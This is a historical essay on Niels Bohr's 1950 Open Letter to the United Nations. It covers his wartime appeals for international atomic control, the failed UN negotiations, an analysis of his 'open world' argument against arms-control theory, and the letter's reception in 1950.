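# Niels Bohr's 1950 Open Letter to the United Nations and the idea of an "open world"

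## Why did Bohr write to the United Nations in 1950?

Niels Bohr (1885–1962) was a Danish physicist who proposed a quantum theory of the atom in 1913 and became one of the leading scientists of the twentieth century. On 9 June 1950 he published his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, in which he argued that only full mutual openness between nations could prevent a nuclear arms race. He called his goal an "open world", in which every country's social conditions, technical enterprises and military preparations would be open to all others. Bohr included long passages from memoranda he had written for American leaders since 1944, revealing to the public that he had tried to prevent the arms race before the first bomb existed.

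Bohr took up international politics late in life, and he brought to it the habits of his institute. The University of Copenhagen founded the Institute for Theoretical Physics for him in 1921, and Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, describes how Bohr made it a meeting place for physicists from many countries. After Hitler came to power in 1933, it became a refuge for Jewish colleagues from Germany. Bohr saw nothing to gain from talking to the German government, but he thought Soviet leaders might listen to the right person. In 1934 the Soviet authorities stopped Peter Kapitza, a Russian physicist who had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years, from returning to England after his summer holiday. Ernest Rutherford, Bohr's old teacher, asked him to sign a joint protest. Bohr answered that a protest might give offence and a personal appeal from a scientist the Russians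 respected would work better. When another Russian colleague, Lev Landau, disappeared in 1938, Bohr wrote directly to Stalin. He later spent six years taking the same approach to the atomic bomb, appealing privately to those in charge.

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940. Early in 1943 Bohr turned down a secret invitation to Britain because he did not believe that anyone could build an atomic bomb in time for the war. In late September he had to flee to Sweden, along with thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent. The Royal Air Force then flew him to England in the bomb bay of an unarmed aircraft. In England he learned that the United States was building huge plants to separate uranium and produce plutonium, and that a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, was to make the bombs. Bohr joined the project as a member of the British team and reached America at the end of the year.

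### The private approaches of 1944

Early in 1944 Bohr wrote from America to Sir John Anderson, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, who ran the British side of the bomb project. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, and to open talks on international control, under which an international body would supervise the materials and plants needed for atomic bombs. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, explained the reasoning in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in abbreviated form in 1964. Bohr knew enough about the Soviet Union to be sure that, as things stood, the wartime alliance would not outlast the war. He also expected that building a bomb, an immense task in 1943, would look much easier to other nations in ten or twenty years. If the Soviet Union learned of the bomb only when it was dropped, it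 would have every reason to distrust its allies and would start building its own.

Anderson and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, sympathised with Bohr but would not back him officially. They advised him in private and agreed that he should talk to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to President Roosevelt. Frankfurter raised the matter with Roosevelt, reported that the President was impressed, and encouraged Bohr to tell Winston Churchill this. Bohr flew back to London in April.

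Bohr did not get his interview with Churchill until 16 May 1944. Sir Henry Dale, President of the Royal Society, had helped arrange it but feared it would go badly. He warned Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, about Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper". The invasion of Normandy was three weeks away. At the meeting, Churchill bickered with Cherwell, who had done nothing to prepare him, and Bohr hardly got to speak.

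Roosevelt gave him a far better hearing. Bohr wrote a memorandum, which Frankfurter passed on, and the President received him on 26 August. Roosevelt said he strongly appreciated Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill at their coming conference in Quebec. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr came away "enormously encouraged".

The two leaders left the atomic questions until they reached Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. On 19 September they initialled an aide-mémoire, a short note of what they had agreed. In it they rejected a suggestion, which Bohr had never made, that the world should be told about the bomb. As Oppenheimer pointed out, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak in confidence to Stalin, and a public announcement only if the two sides reached an understanding. Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan,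 after "mature deliberation". Finally, they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill went further in a letter to Cherwell, writing that Bohr ought perhaps to be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

The suspicion had much to do with Kapitza. When Bohr arrived in London that April, a letter from this old colleague was waiting for him at the Soviet embassy. Kapitza had heard of Bohr's escape from Denmark and invited him to work in Moscow. Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed that this might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. Together they drafted a warm refusal, which explained Bohr's travels as preparation for scientific co-operation after the war. Although British intelligence had helped write the reply, Churchill still saw the exchange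 as a channel of communication with Moscow. Bohr probably didn't help himself by sending a further note after his talk with Roosevelt, in which he emphasized the close ties between scientists of different countries and proposed that they might help to prepare the ground. Oppenheimer thought that this note "may have had unhappy consequences".

Aaserud attributes the distrust mainly to Bohr's contact with Kapitza, and less to his talks with Frankfurter, who had no clearance. Roosevelt may have been more troubled by the talks with Frankfurter. Three days after Hyde Park, he summoned Cherwell and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) describes Roosevelt as "very much disturbed in regard to security". He wanted to know how far Bohr had got into the project, whether people trusted him, and how Frankfurter knew about it at all. Bush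 told him that Frankfurter had almost certainly heard of it from someone other than Bohr. They also discussed the Russian invitation and the fact that Bohr had declined it.

Bush also recorded his understanding of Bohr's ideas, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr meant. He believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, use it to threaten Germany, and let Britain and America control it after the war to keep the peace. The misunderstanding in the aide-mémoire is less surprising given that someone as well placed as Bush had also misunderstood Bohr. Even a clearer speaker might not have succeeded, since Churchill still opposed telling Stalin anything in July 1945, as the first test approached.

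Bohr's defenders soon cleared his name. Cherwell and Anderson vouched for him, and Bush reported in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and General Groves, the head of the American project, saw little danger of indiscretion. But Bohr had lost his access to the President. He wrote another memorandum in March 1945, as the founding conference of the United Nations approached, and Roosevelt died on 12 April, perhaps without having read it. Bush passed Bohr's papers to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, whom Bohr had wanted to see but never could. In June a committee advising Stimson agreed that the Americans should talk to the Soviet Union about the future of atomic energy at the Potsdam conference. But at the conference in July, President Truman walked over to Stalin, without his own interpreter, and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Bohr was back in England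 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

### From Hiroshima to the deadlock at the United Nations

Five days later, *The Times* published an article under Bohr's name that summarized his views but omitted his dealings with the two governments. He then went home to Denmark. He no longer had to keep the bomb's existence secret, but he still preferred to meet statesmen privately, and for a while it seemed governments might establish international control without his help.

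In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the question. The committee turned to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal that included Oppenheimer. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), delivered in March, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and leave the harmless uses to individual nations. Inspectors would not have to guess at a nation's intentions, because running one of the forbidden plants would be a violation whatever its purpose.

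Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr was unhappy with the board's plan because it was not built squarely on the abolition of all secrecy. Oppenheimer's answer was that the board had stated this principle, though along with much else. Their positions were closer than this suggests, since American staff officers concluded that the plan, if carried out, would leave no military secrets. They disagreed about whether openness or control should come first. The board treated openness as a result of control, while Bohr had come to think that nobody would agree to control until a first large step towards openness had created some trust. Bohr also complained about the pace, telling Oppenheimer that the moment called for action and that "It was an action to make the bomb."

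The American government turned the report into the Baruch Plan, its proposal for international control, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. *International atom control urged* summarises the offer as a promise that the United States would destroy its stock of bombs and reveal its nuclear secrets if no country could veto the new agency's inspections and enforcement. The Soviet Union rejected this. In June 1947 it proposed a separate convention to outlaw atomic weapons, and a control commission with limited rights of inspection that would be subject to the Security Council veto. The majority in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for negotiating an agreement, repeatedly voted for the American plan, but no system of control could work without the Soviet Union, which had voted against it.

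On 17 May 1948 the Commission voted, nine to two, to suspend its work. By then its members had come to use some of Bohr's language. They wrote in their final report that atomic energy required "new standards of openness in the dealings of one country with another", and that the majority had been unable to bring the Soviet Union to agree. The National Security Council, which advises the American President on defence and foreign policy, quoted the report in a draft paper on atomic warfare.

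### The approach to Marshall

Bohr's most detailed appeal to the American government bears the same date. He had already raised the matter in Washington in 1946 with the Acting Secretary of State, according to a talk Oppenheimer gave at Los Alamos in 1964 (*J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Meade, 2023). He reached George Marshall, who became Secretary in 1947, through John McCloy, the president of the World Bank and a former Assistant Secretary of War. McCloy visited Bohr near Copenhagen in October 1947, and a top-secret note of what he heard there appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948* (1976).

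Bohr told McCloy that Russian nuclear scientists were as capable as any in the world. He said the West underrated Soviet technology because it judged by its own standards and forgot how much effort the Soviet state could concentrate on one task if it accepted the waste. He expected a Soviet bomb within sixteen or eighteen months, by February or April 1949. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, about four months after the later date. He wanted the West to offer the Russians a plan and thought scientists working together might produce one, but he gave McCloy no details.

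Bohr detailed his proposal in a memorandum dated 17 May 1948, which he submitted to Marshall as the basis for talks in Washington that June. He asked the United States to make a public offer of openness on a mutual basis. Bohr hoped Marshall would tell the UN General Assembly in Paris that autumn that America was ready to do away with secrets. Officials gave the idea some attention, since the U.S. Department of State lists a memorandum to Marshall about it dated 20 August. But according to Oppenheimer, Marshall did not say this in Paris.

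By August the Department had already chosen other tactics for Paris. In the U.S. Department of State's *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire of August 2, 1948* (1948), it told the British embassy that the Americans meant to hold the Soviet delegates to the specific proposals on which the Commission had spent two years, since they considered that record the majority's "strongest point in the security field". They thought a wide-open debate would suit the Soviet Union, whose delegates they considered better at propaganda. An American offer to abolish secrecy would have started such a debate. Bohr's request therefore fitted badly with the Department's plans, though that may not be the whole reason for Marshall's silence. The Soviet blockade of Berlin, which had begun in June, also made any large gesture towards Moscow harder. On 4 November the UN General Assembly (1948) called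 on the Atomic Energy Commission to resume its sessions, but the two sides came no closer.

### The situation in early 1950

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly. Savage (1949), in *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff*, noted that George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planners, told his staff the news on 19 September and had them draft answers for when Truman announced it. Bohr had forecast this, but the test also mattered to him because it shrank the American lead. Since 1944 he had asked the side with the lead to move first, because it had something to give up.

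Truman responded on 31 January 1950 by announcing that the United States would continue developing the hydrogen bomb, which draws its energy from the fusion of light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Bohr had known during the war that such a bomb might be possible and had alluded to it in his letters to Anderson, Roosevelt and Churchill. The State Department's Policy Planning Staff was still drafting a paper on international control. A week before Truman's announcement, Hickerson (1950) objected in *Comments on Policy Planning Staff Draft Paper on International Control* that the kind of agreement the staff had in mind would rest largely on Soviet good faith, and that the Soviet record in such matters was "well known".

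Bohr explained his change of method near the beginning of the Open Letter. He had been reluctant to join the public debate as long as the negotiations at the United Nations might still have produced an early result. He now felt that, in "the present critical situation", an account of his views and experiences might help restart the discussion. He added that he wrote entirely on his own responsibility and had consulted no government. He did not mention his interview with Churchill or the order to watch him, and he excused the hesitation of governments as a natural response to so unusual a proposal. Aaserud sees the letter as a momentary departure from confidential approaches, to which Bohr then returned without much success. In June 1950, though, Bohr had run out of statesmen to persuade in private, and in his closing lines he asked individuals as well as nations to demand an open world.

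## What does the letter propose, and does its argument hold?

About half of the Open Letter is quotation. Bohr begins with a short account of how he learned of the bomb project and what he hoped might come of it. He then quotes at length from his memoranda of 3 July 1944, 24 March 1945 and 17 May 1948, linking the passages with a few paragraphs of narrative, and ends with a general argument and an appeal for an open world. Over those four years he changed his mind about what had to come first, so the memoranda repeat each other less than he suggests when he reaches the last one and apologises for repeating himself.

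### From consultation to openness

In a July 1944 memorandum, Bohr asked for early talks among the wartime allies. He wanted governments to discuss what each would concede to make control possible, and he thought that only such a discussion would let any of them judge whether the others were sincere. He treated openness as a concession, writing that states would hardly agree to exchange information and reveal their industrial and military efforts unless they got "a compensating guarantee of common security." He left the details of how control would work for later.

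By March 1945 Bohr was suggesting how international control might work. Everyone would have access to full information about scientific discoveries, and every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would be open to international control. A standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, would keep track of new developments and recommend changes to the control measures. The organisation would decide, on the committee's advice, the terms on which countries could use atomic energy in industry, with safeguards to stop anyone assembling the material in explosive form. This was the closest Bohr came to describing an inspectorate. He also thought the access that security required would remove obstacles to learning how people in other countries lived, and that respect between nations could hardly last without such knowledge.

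The memorandum of May 1948 reverses the order. In 1944 Bohr had treated openness as a concession that control would require, but now he wanted openness to come before agreement on control. The United Nations had failed to reach that agreement, and he concluded that it should focus on openness itself. He wanted Marshall to make an offer that would give each partner information "of any kind desired" about conditions in the others' countries. Agreement on control could follow once they had a true picture of one another. This version omits the committee of experts. The closing lines of the 1950 letter go a little further and welcome a first move "from any side".

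### What openness covers

Bohr's open world covers far more than atomic plants. He wanted free discussion of social and cultural developments across all borders, and he extended the argument to medicine, which he said had created its own means of "extinguishing life on a terrifying scale". His proposal was this broad because he hoped openness would stop nations from suspecting each other, and any large subject that stays closed leaves room for suspicion. Access to the right plants might be enough if the aim were only to catch secret bomb-making.

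Bohr set no limit on openness in the letter. Oppenheimer recalled one in lectures printed by The New York Review of Books. He said Bohr thought people needed privacy because they have to make mistakes and correct them as they learn, but that everything that might threaten the security of the world had, in principle, to be open. This demand is narrower than the letter's call for information of any kind desired, and it would have been easier to defend.

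Bohr supports the wider demand by comparing nations with citizens. He argues that people within a country can work together for the common welfare only if the country's general conditions are publicly known, and that the same is true of nations. But citizens also have courts and police when knowledge does not produce agreement. Bohr allows that the world may eventually need "judicial and administrative international authorities" but does not describe them.

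Bohr proposed no treaty text, timetable or penalties. He did not explain who would settle a dispute over a refused request for information, or what should happen to the bombs that already existed. Some of these omissions were deliberate, since he had told Roosevelt that only statesmen could judge what was politically possible. But they leave it unclear how much he wanted governments to do. He thought that even a common declaration in favour of openness would do good, and signing one would commit a government to far less than admitting foreign inspectors to its arsenals.

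### The argument step by step

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The great danger is a competition in atomic weapons that nations prepare in secret. Any advantage one of them gains will be temporary, while the menace to all of them will last.
2. Ordinary methods of control cannot prevent such a competition.
3. Control that could prevent it requires openness about science, industry and military preparations.
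4. Openness also builds the confidence that nations need before they will agree to control, because closed borders distort what each knows of the others' actions and motives.
5. The countries that lead in the new technology should offer mutual openness first, since they have the most valuable information to give.
6. The offer does good even if others reject it. Any government that refused would be making "a confession of lack of confidence" in its own cause.

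Bohr sums up by writing that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". He is claiming that openness is both necessary for common security ("only") and sufficient for it ("guarantee"). His reasoning supports the first claim much better than the second.

### Secrecy and competition

An arms race can also happen in the open. After Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb, Soviet planners could anticipate the weapon without spies. Bohr himself had noticed that news could speed up a race. In the note he sent Roosevelt after their talk in 1944, which a Soviet physics journal reprinted in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), he warned that any leaked information about American success, "however scanty", had probably intensified work elsewhere.

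Bohr could have answered that a leak gives the side receiving it only partial information and no assurance, whereas mutual openness would show each side how far the other had got and what it was building. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing has to prepare for the worst it can imagine, and openness would remove that motive for arming. But a state may also want the bomb because a rival has it, or because it wants to threaten a neighbour, and openness would not remove those motives.

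### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

Bohr expected detection to be fairly easy. In March 1945 he argued that the special character of the work needed to make the active materials would "greatly facilitate" control, even if the techniques were refined, provided that inspectors had a guaranteed right to supervise. He was presumably thinking of the huge plants he had learned about in 1943.

A simple calculation, which is not Bohr's, illustrates why this matters. Suppose that restraint is worth 3 to a state, undetected cheating is worth 5, and detected cheating is worth 0. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is below 0.4. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss a good deal of it.

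Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach a similar result with a fuller model, in which two states bargain repeatedly and one of them may secretly arm. If inspection reveals whether that state is arming but nothing else of military use, some level of monitoring short of certainty will always support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. They also agree with Bohr about the plants. Reactors and the installations that enrich uranium or extract plutonium are usually large and few, work slowly, and are hard to disguise. Their slowness gives inspectors more time to find a secret plant. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding one in any one year, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three.

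The board that drew up the American plan of 1946 was much less hopeful. Barnard and colleagues concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that left the dangerous plants in national hands and relied on inspectors to watch them. Inspectors would have to find plants and also make sure that nobody diverted material from known ones. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes by passing a gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would need to know as much as the operators, since nobody can search intelligently for a process he has never heard of. The board also doubted that first-rate people would want such a dreary job.

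Bohr's wider openness would help with some of this, because inspectors could keep up with the science if all discoveries were public. But a cheat would hide any discovery that made cheating easier, and Bohr predicted in the same memorandum that simpler methods of production would be found very soon. He was confident that control would survive such improvements, but gave no technical reason in the passages he published.

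The 40% figure also depends on assumptions that the letter does nothing to secure. The zero for detected cheating assumes that other states punish the cheat. If they only protest, and a state that gets caught keeps a weapon worth 2, cheating is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 67%. If they do punish cheating but a secret bomb is worth 10 instead of 5, the threshold is 70%. The calculation also leaves out time, though Barnard and colleagues insisted that danger signals must come early enough for other nations to act. It leaves out false alarms, which could wreck an agreement between two honest parties. It also covers only the production of new material. By 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union both had some already, and a state can hide finished bombs without running a plant.

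Instruments also cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to tolerate.

### What openness costs a closed society

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection often endangers the state that lets inspectors in, a possibility the illustration has so far left out, and that this danger is the main reason states so rarely limit their arms. An inspector who visits a base to look for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the other side would do better to attack the inspected state or arm against it. Sometimes no level of access meets both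 conditions.

To include this in the invented numbers, suppose that an arms race with no agreement is worth 2 to a state, less than the 3 it gets from restraint. If inspectors learn things that reduce the state's security by 1.5, restraint under inspection is worth only 1.5. The state will then refuse the agreement even if it never meant to cheat, however good the inspectors are at their job.

Inspections would expose some countries more than others. Coe and Vaynman compare two cases. In one country, the press is free and civilians own the plants, so inspectors would find little that was not already public. In the other, the government controls the press and the army runs the plants, so the same visit might expose military weaknesses, the state of the economy or dissent within the country's own ranks. This was a real worry in Bohr's day. The sociologist Edward Shils, in *The Failure of the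 United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written as the talks collapsed in 1948, judged that Soviet leaders saw the iron curtain against foreign observers as one of their most important strategic defences. In October 1946 their delegates would not commit even to an international survey of uranium deposits, and Andrei Gromyko, who led them, said that national control was sufficient.

Bohr partly concedes the point. He writes that removing barriers would mean "greater modifications in administrative practices" in countries building new social structures "in temporary seclusion" than in countries with long traditions of government and foreign contact, and he asks all nations to help with the difficulty. This is a very polite description of Stalin's Soviet Union, and it treats the difficulty as administrative. Bohr seems to have known it was more than that. Oppenheimer quotes a remark he sent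 to Marshall in 1948, that there was hardly any need to enlarge upon what it would mean if social conditions everywhere "were open for judgment and comparison". Bohr evidently expected the comparison to damage at least one country.

Bohr does not reply specifically to the concern about military exposure. He states a general rule that any argument for keeping barriers must be weighed against the benefits of common knowledge and reduced tension. This is reasonable, but a general who fears a surprise attack will give most weight to the risk of exposure, and Bohr does not say who would provide the guarantee of security he had called for in 1944.

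Coe and Vaynman's work gives some support to Bohr's order of events. If an open society loses little by being inspected, then states in an already open world would accept atomic inspection much more easily, as he believed. The difficulty is the transition, when a closed state has to give up its protection before it can count on the new arrangement.

### Would openness spread the bomb?

Openness could also teach other countries how to make the weapon. Bohr replied in his note to Roosevelt that physicists everywhere had known the basic principles in outline since before the war. He added that German expertise would become available to all the great victorious powers once Germany fell. He repeated the first point in the memorandum of March 1945, so it appears in the Open Letter too.

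It is a good reply on physics but says less about engineering, which the American board treated more carefully in its chapter on disclosure, reprinted as Oppenheimer's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The board admitted that theoretical knowledge alone could help a rival by ruling out dead ends and letting it work on several stages at once. This might save a year or so, or no significant time, and the rival would still need a major programme lasting many years. The board accepted the risk because nobody can negotiate control of something they do not understand.

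But it wanted to release the information in stages. Negotiators would get the mostly theoretical information they needed to follow the discussion, and the new international authority would get practical details as it took over each kind of work. A committee of wartime laboratory heads and other scientists had already advised against releasing a third category of information, on making weapons and running production plants, without effective international control.

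Bohr's wording in 1948 makes no such distinction. Information of any kind desired would include the third category, and every country in an open world could read it, including those with no bomb programme yet. Bohr himself forecast that production would become simpler, which makes this more troubling, because good instructions would then be useful to more and more states. The expert committee of 1945 offered him an answer, since it could have decided what to release and when. A staged release would have fitted his purpose quite well.

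### Does openness create trust or presuppose it?

Bohr's argument depends on openness producing confidence, yet he also describes openness as something nations would hardly grant without confidence. In 1944 he wanted an agreement "in true confidence". By 1950 he blamed the failure of the United Nations talks on a lack of confidence. Shils reports that most delegates had come to a similar view, that even if they agreed on a control system, the mutual confidence needed to run it would be missing. In August 1948 the US Department of State told the British that the deadlock over atomic energy came from the Soviet Union's whole attitude towards the world community. If so, it is hard to see why the Soviet government would begin by opening its borders.

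The problem is less circular than it looks, because trust can grow gradually. A small step may require only a little trust and create somewhat more. Bohr sometimes had such steps in mind. In March 1945 he suggested that governments need only begin by asking each other what they would do if atomic energy became a practical reality. The common declaration he mentions in 1950 would also be a modest start. But the offer he urged on Marshall was a large step, and he never explained how to get from the easy steps to the hard ones.

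Coe and Vaynman argue that with good enough monitoring, a state does not have to trust its rival, since it will notice cheating and can respond. On this view, Bohr asked for more confidence than an agreement requires. But the inspected state still has to trust that the other side will not exploit what it learns, so Bohr was right that inspection alone does not solve the problem of trust.

Bohr also assumed that much of the distrust between the powers came from bad information, or what he called the "distortion of facts and motives". Sometimes it does, but two governments may also understand each other well and want incompatible things, and a clearer view of a hostile neighbour is not reassuring. Bohr acknowledged "deep-rooted divergences" between the powers and hoped that the common danger would outweigh them.

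### The offer and the refusal

Bohr asked the United States to propose an exchange, rather than publish its secrets and wait for others to follow. If the Soviet Union refused, the Americans would have given nothing away, which answers the charge that he was recommending a reckless gesture.

The offer is also weaker because it was safe to make. A government that expected a refusal could make the same proposal merely to embarrass its rival, so the proposal would prove little about the government's good faith. Soviet leaders would have had some reason for suspicion, since Bohr recommended the offer partly because it would put those who refused in "a position difficult to maintain". Three years earlier he had warned that an approach made too late might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. By 1948 the approach was late, and Bohr's plan put some pressure on those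 who might refuse.

The pressure works only if people interpret a refusal as Bohr did. A government may have good military reasons to keep foreigners out, whatever it thinks of its cause. Coe and Vaynman give the example of Britain between the wars, which resisted inspection because it feared revealing weaknesses in its forces. Such a refusal suggests military weakness but is not evidence about the merits of a country's social system.

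Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, shows how easily a Soviet writer could turn Bohr's argument around. He admired Bohr's alarm about the bomb but thought the open world a naive dream, since capitalism depended on industrial secrets and profited from preparing for war. He quoted the sentence about the confession with approval, and wrote that the Soviet people were sure of their cause and needed only peace. To make the quotation fit, he inserted a gloss saying that the course others were reluctant to enter was "true international cooperation", where Bohr had meant openness.

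Bohr expected the offer to appeal to "people all over the world", whose opinion would make it politically damaging for a government to refuse. But a government that controlled its newspapers could keep the offer from its people or describe it as a trick, so the method was weakest in the Soviet Union, where Bohr most needed it to work. Suvorov's article introduced the first Russian publication of the Open Letter, thirty-five years after Bohr wrote it.

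## How was the letter received, and how have historians judged it?

Bohr dated his letter Friday 9 June 1950, and the press had it by the following Monday. A United Press correspondent in Copenhagen filed a short story, which a New Zealand newspaper printed on page 5 as *Scientist Warns of Danger of Atomic Deadlock* (Greymouth Evening Star, 1950). It described Bohr as a Nobel prizewinner who had helped to make the bombs that devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and reported that he wanted a free exchange of scientific information to break the deadlock over atomic control. Bohr had asked for much more, since he wanted arms factories opened as well as laboratories. The story also omitted probably the most newsworthy part of the letter, that a year before Hiroshima Bohr had urged Roosevelt to head off an arms race.

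Fellow scientists read the letter more carefully. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had set up after the war to press for international control, discussed it in its *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1950) of 19 July. The Federation told its members that the openness Bohr proposed went far beyond relaxing technical secrecy. It also guessed, from his cautious style, that he had found the American proposals of 1946 too little and too late. The Federation admired the letter but did not try to show that the Soviet Union would accept the offer. It wrote that Bohr was confident at least of the "propaganda value of a clear stand for openness", so even his supporters saw the offer partly as a move in the Cold War.

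The Federation sent out extra copies for the cost of postage. *Science* had printed the full text on 7 July, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted it in its July issue as *For an Open World* (Bohr, 1950). American scientists could therefore read the whole letter within weeks, while Soviet physicists had to wait until October 1985 for a Russian text. Suvorov, who introduced the Russian text, supposed that Bohr had sent the letter to specialist journals because he did not expect it to influence events. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Bohr's closing appeal to individuals in all countries.

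American diplomats also took notice. The State Department's *Index* to its published papers for 1950 lists Bohr on pages 75–79 and 102, among the papers on international control. Eugenie Anderson, the American ambassador in Copenhagen, appears on pages 75–76. Henrik Kauffmann, the Danish ambassador in Washington, appears on pages 76–77 with Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic questions at the State Department. So the embassy probably reported on Bohr, and Kauffmann probably discussed him with Arneson. Kauffmann, an old ally, had helped bring Bohr and Frankfurter together in 1943. The American government did not take up Bohr's proposal.

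It is unclear whether the UN secretariat ever answered Bohr, or what the Danish public made of the letter. According to the *F. A. S. Newsletter* of 1 June, Secretary-General Trygve Lie had just spent five weeks taking his own ten-point peace programme to the four main powers. His second point was to resume UN talks on banning atomic and hydrogen weapons and controlling atomic energy, the kind of negotiation that Bohr now thought would fail unless openness came first.

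### The Stockholm Appeal

Bohr's letter also had to compete with the Stockholm Appeal, a petition from a left-wing peace meeting in Stockholm. It called for an absolute ban on atomic weapons, enforced by rigorous international control, and declared that the first government to use the bomb should be treated as a war criminal. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie headed the communist-aligned movement that circulated it. On 27 May Vienna radio reported 100,000 signatures in that city alone, and the organisers eventually claimed hundreds of millions worldwide.

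Just after the Open Letter came out, Bohr was publicly asked to sign the Stockholm Appeal. He "flatly refused", as the Federation of American Scientists put it, because the Appeal did not ask for openness. Aaserud confirms that Bohr objected strongly and insisted that any approach had to start from a full exchange of information among nations.

The Appeal did call for strict control, but Bohr thought openness had to come first, an objection he had also made to the American plan of 1946. If governments signed a ban while their countries stayed closed, nobody could tell whether they were keeping it. The clause against first use would also have constrained the United States more than the Soviet Union, because the Americans still had many more bombs and relied on them to offset the large Soviet army. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, reportedly called the Appeal "basic hypocrisy".

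Bohr's refusal to sign the Stockholm Appeal was consistent, but it left him isolated. He had just asked ordinary people to demand an open world, yet he could not join the one mass movement then collecting signatures against the bomb. The Appeal probably hurt him in the West as well. Many Americans regarded it as Soviet propaganda, and a scientist who called for understanding with Moscow that summer could easily be taken for one of its supporters.

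### The Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June, sixteen days after the date on Bohr's letter. Barely a day later, Peter Roberts, a Conservative British MP, called for atomic war against North Korea. In Washington, Senator Brewster and Representative Bentsen suggested threatening to use the bomb unless the North Koreans withdrew. The South Korean consul in San Francisco wanted it dropped on Manchuria instead, where he said factories were supplying the invaders. Few people expected the American government to use the bomb in such a local war, and the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote to *The Times* that it would be "most ineffective" there.

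The war also made Americans less willing to give up secrets. On 12 July the House of Representatives passed a bill that had been abandoned for that session. It would let the heads of several agencies suspend employees they considered security risks. Members took five minutes to extend it from the floor, without opposition, to the Department of Justice and the Department of Commerce, which ran the Census and the Weather Bureau.

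Before the Korean War, there had been some movement toward openness in the United States. In May 1950 Gordon Dean, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested releasing information that the Russians must already have known in order to build their bomb, and the Commission was about to publish an illustrated book on the effects of atomic weapons. But releasing what a rival already knew was still far from offering "information of any kind desired".

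The Federation of American Scientists saw the Korean War as almost a textbook example of the danger that international control was meant to avert, and asked what would restrain either side from striking first once they were more evenly matched. Bohr would have agreed, but governments drew the opposite lesson. American officials had proposed a large military build-up in the spring, but Truman had hesitated over the cost. After the invasion he accepted the proposal, and the defence budget more than tripled.

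The Korean War explains why people forgot the letter so quickly, but it is a much weaker explanation for why no government acted on it, because Marshall had passed over the same proposal in 1948 and Truman had already chosen to develop the hydrogen bomb. Without the war, the public would probably have discussed the letter for longer, but Washington would probably have responded in much the same way.

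### What Bohr did afterwards

Bohr went back to private diplomacy. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race. Bohr eventually decided not to sign it. Aaserud gives the same reason as for the Stockholm Appeal, that Bohr wanted any approach to begin with openness. By not signing, Bohr missed a part in the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the manifesto and were the most lasting result of the scientists' peace campaigns. Scientists from East and West discussed disarmament there for decades.

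Bohr put more and more of his effort into scientific co-operation, where he could get something done. In 1955 he spoke at the first Atoms for Peace Conference, which Oppenheimer regarded as a modest but real beginning in lowering the barriers to communication. The only Danish contribution to the second conference was a joint paper by an American and a Russian. Oppenheimer recalls how proud Bohr was of it in Meade's transcript of the Los Alamos talk. Bohr also helped to found CERN, the European nuclear research centre near Geneva, and to keep it free of NATO's military concerns. He visited the Soviet Union again not long before he died on 18 November 1962.

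*The Times*'s obituary of Bohr, which MacTutor's *Niels Bohr* reproduces, called the letter an "eloquent appeal" for a world in which nobody could prepare a war in secret. By then the letter was remembered as a sign of Bohr's good character, and its central practical proposal, made to Marshall, had been forgotten.

### The historians and their sources

Three accounts appeared in 1964, all by people close to the people or the papers involved. Oppenheimer published a shortened version of his lectures. Bohr's son Aage, who had gone with him to Los Alamos and in whom he confided, wrote about the war years. Margaret Gowing published the official history of the British project, *Britain and Atomic Energy, 1939–1945*.

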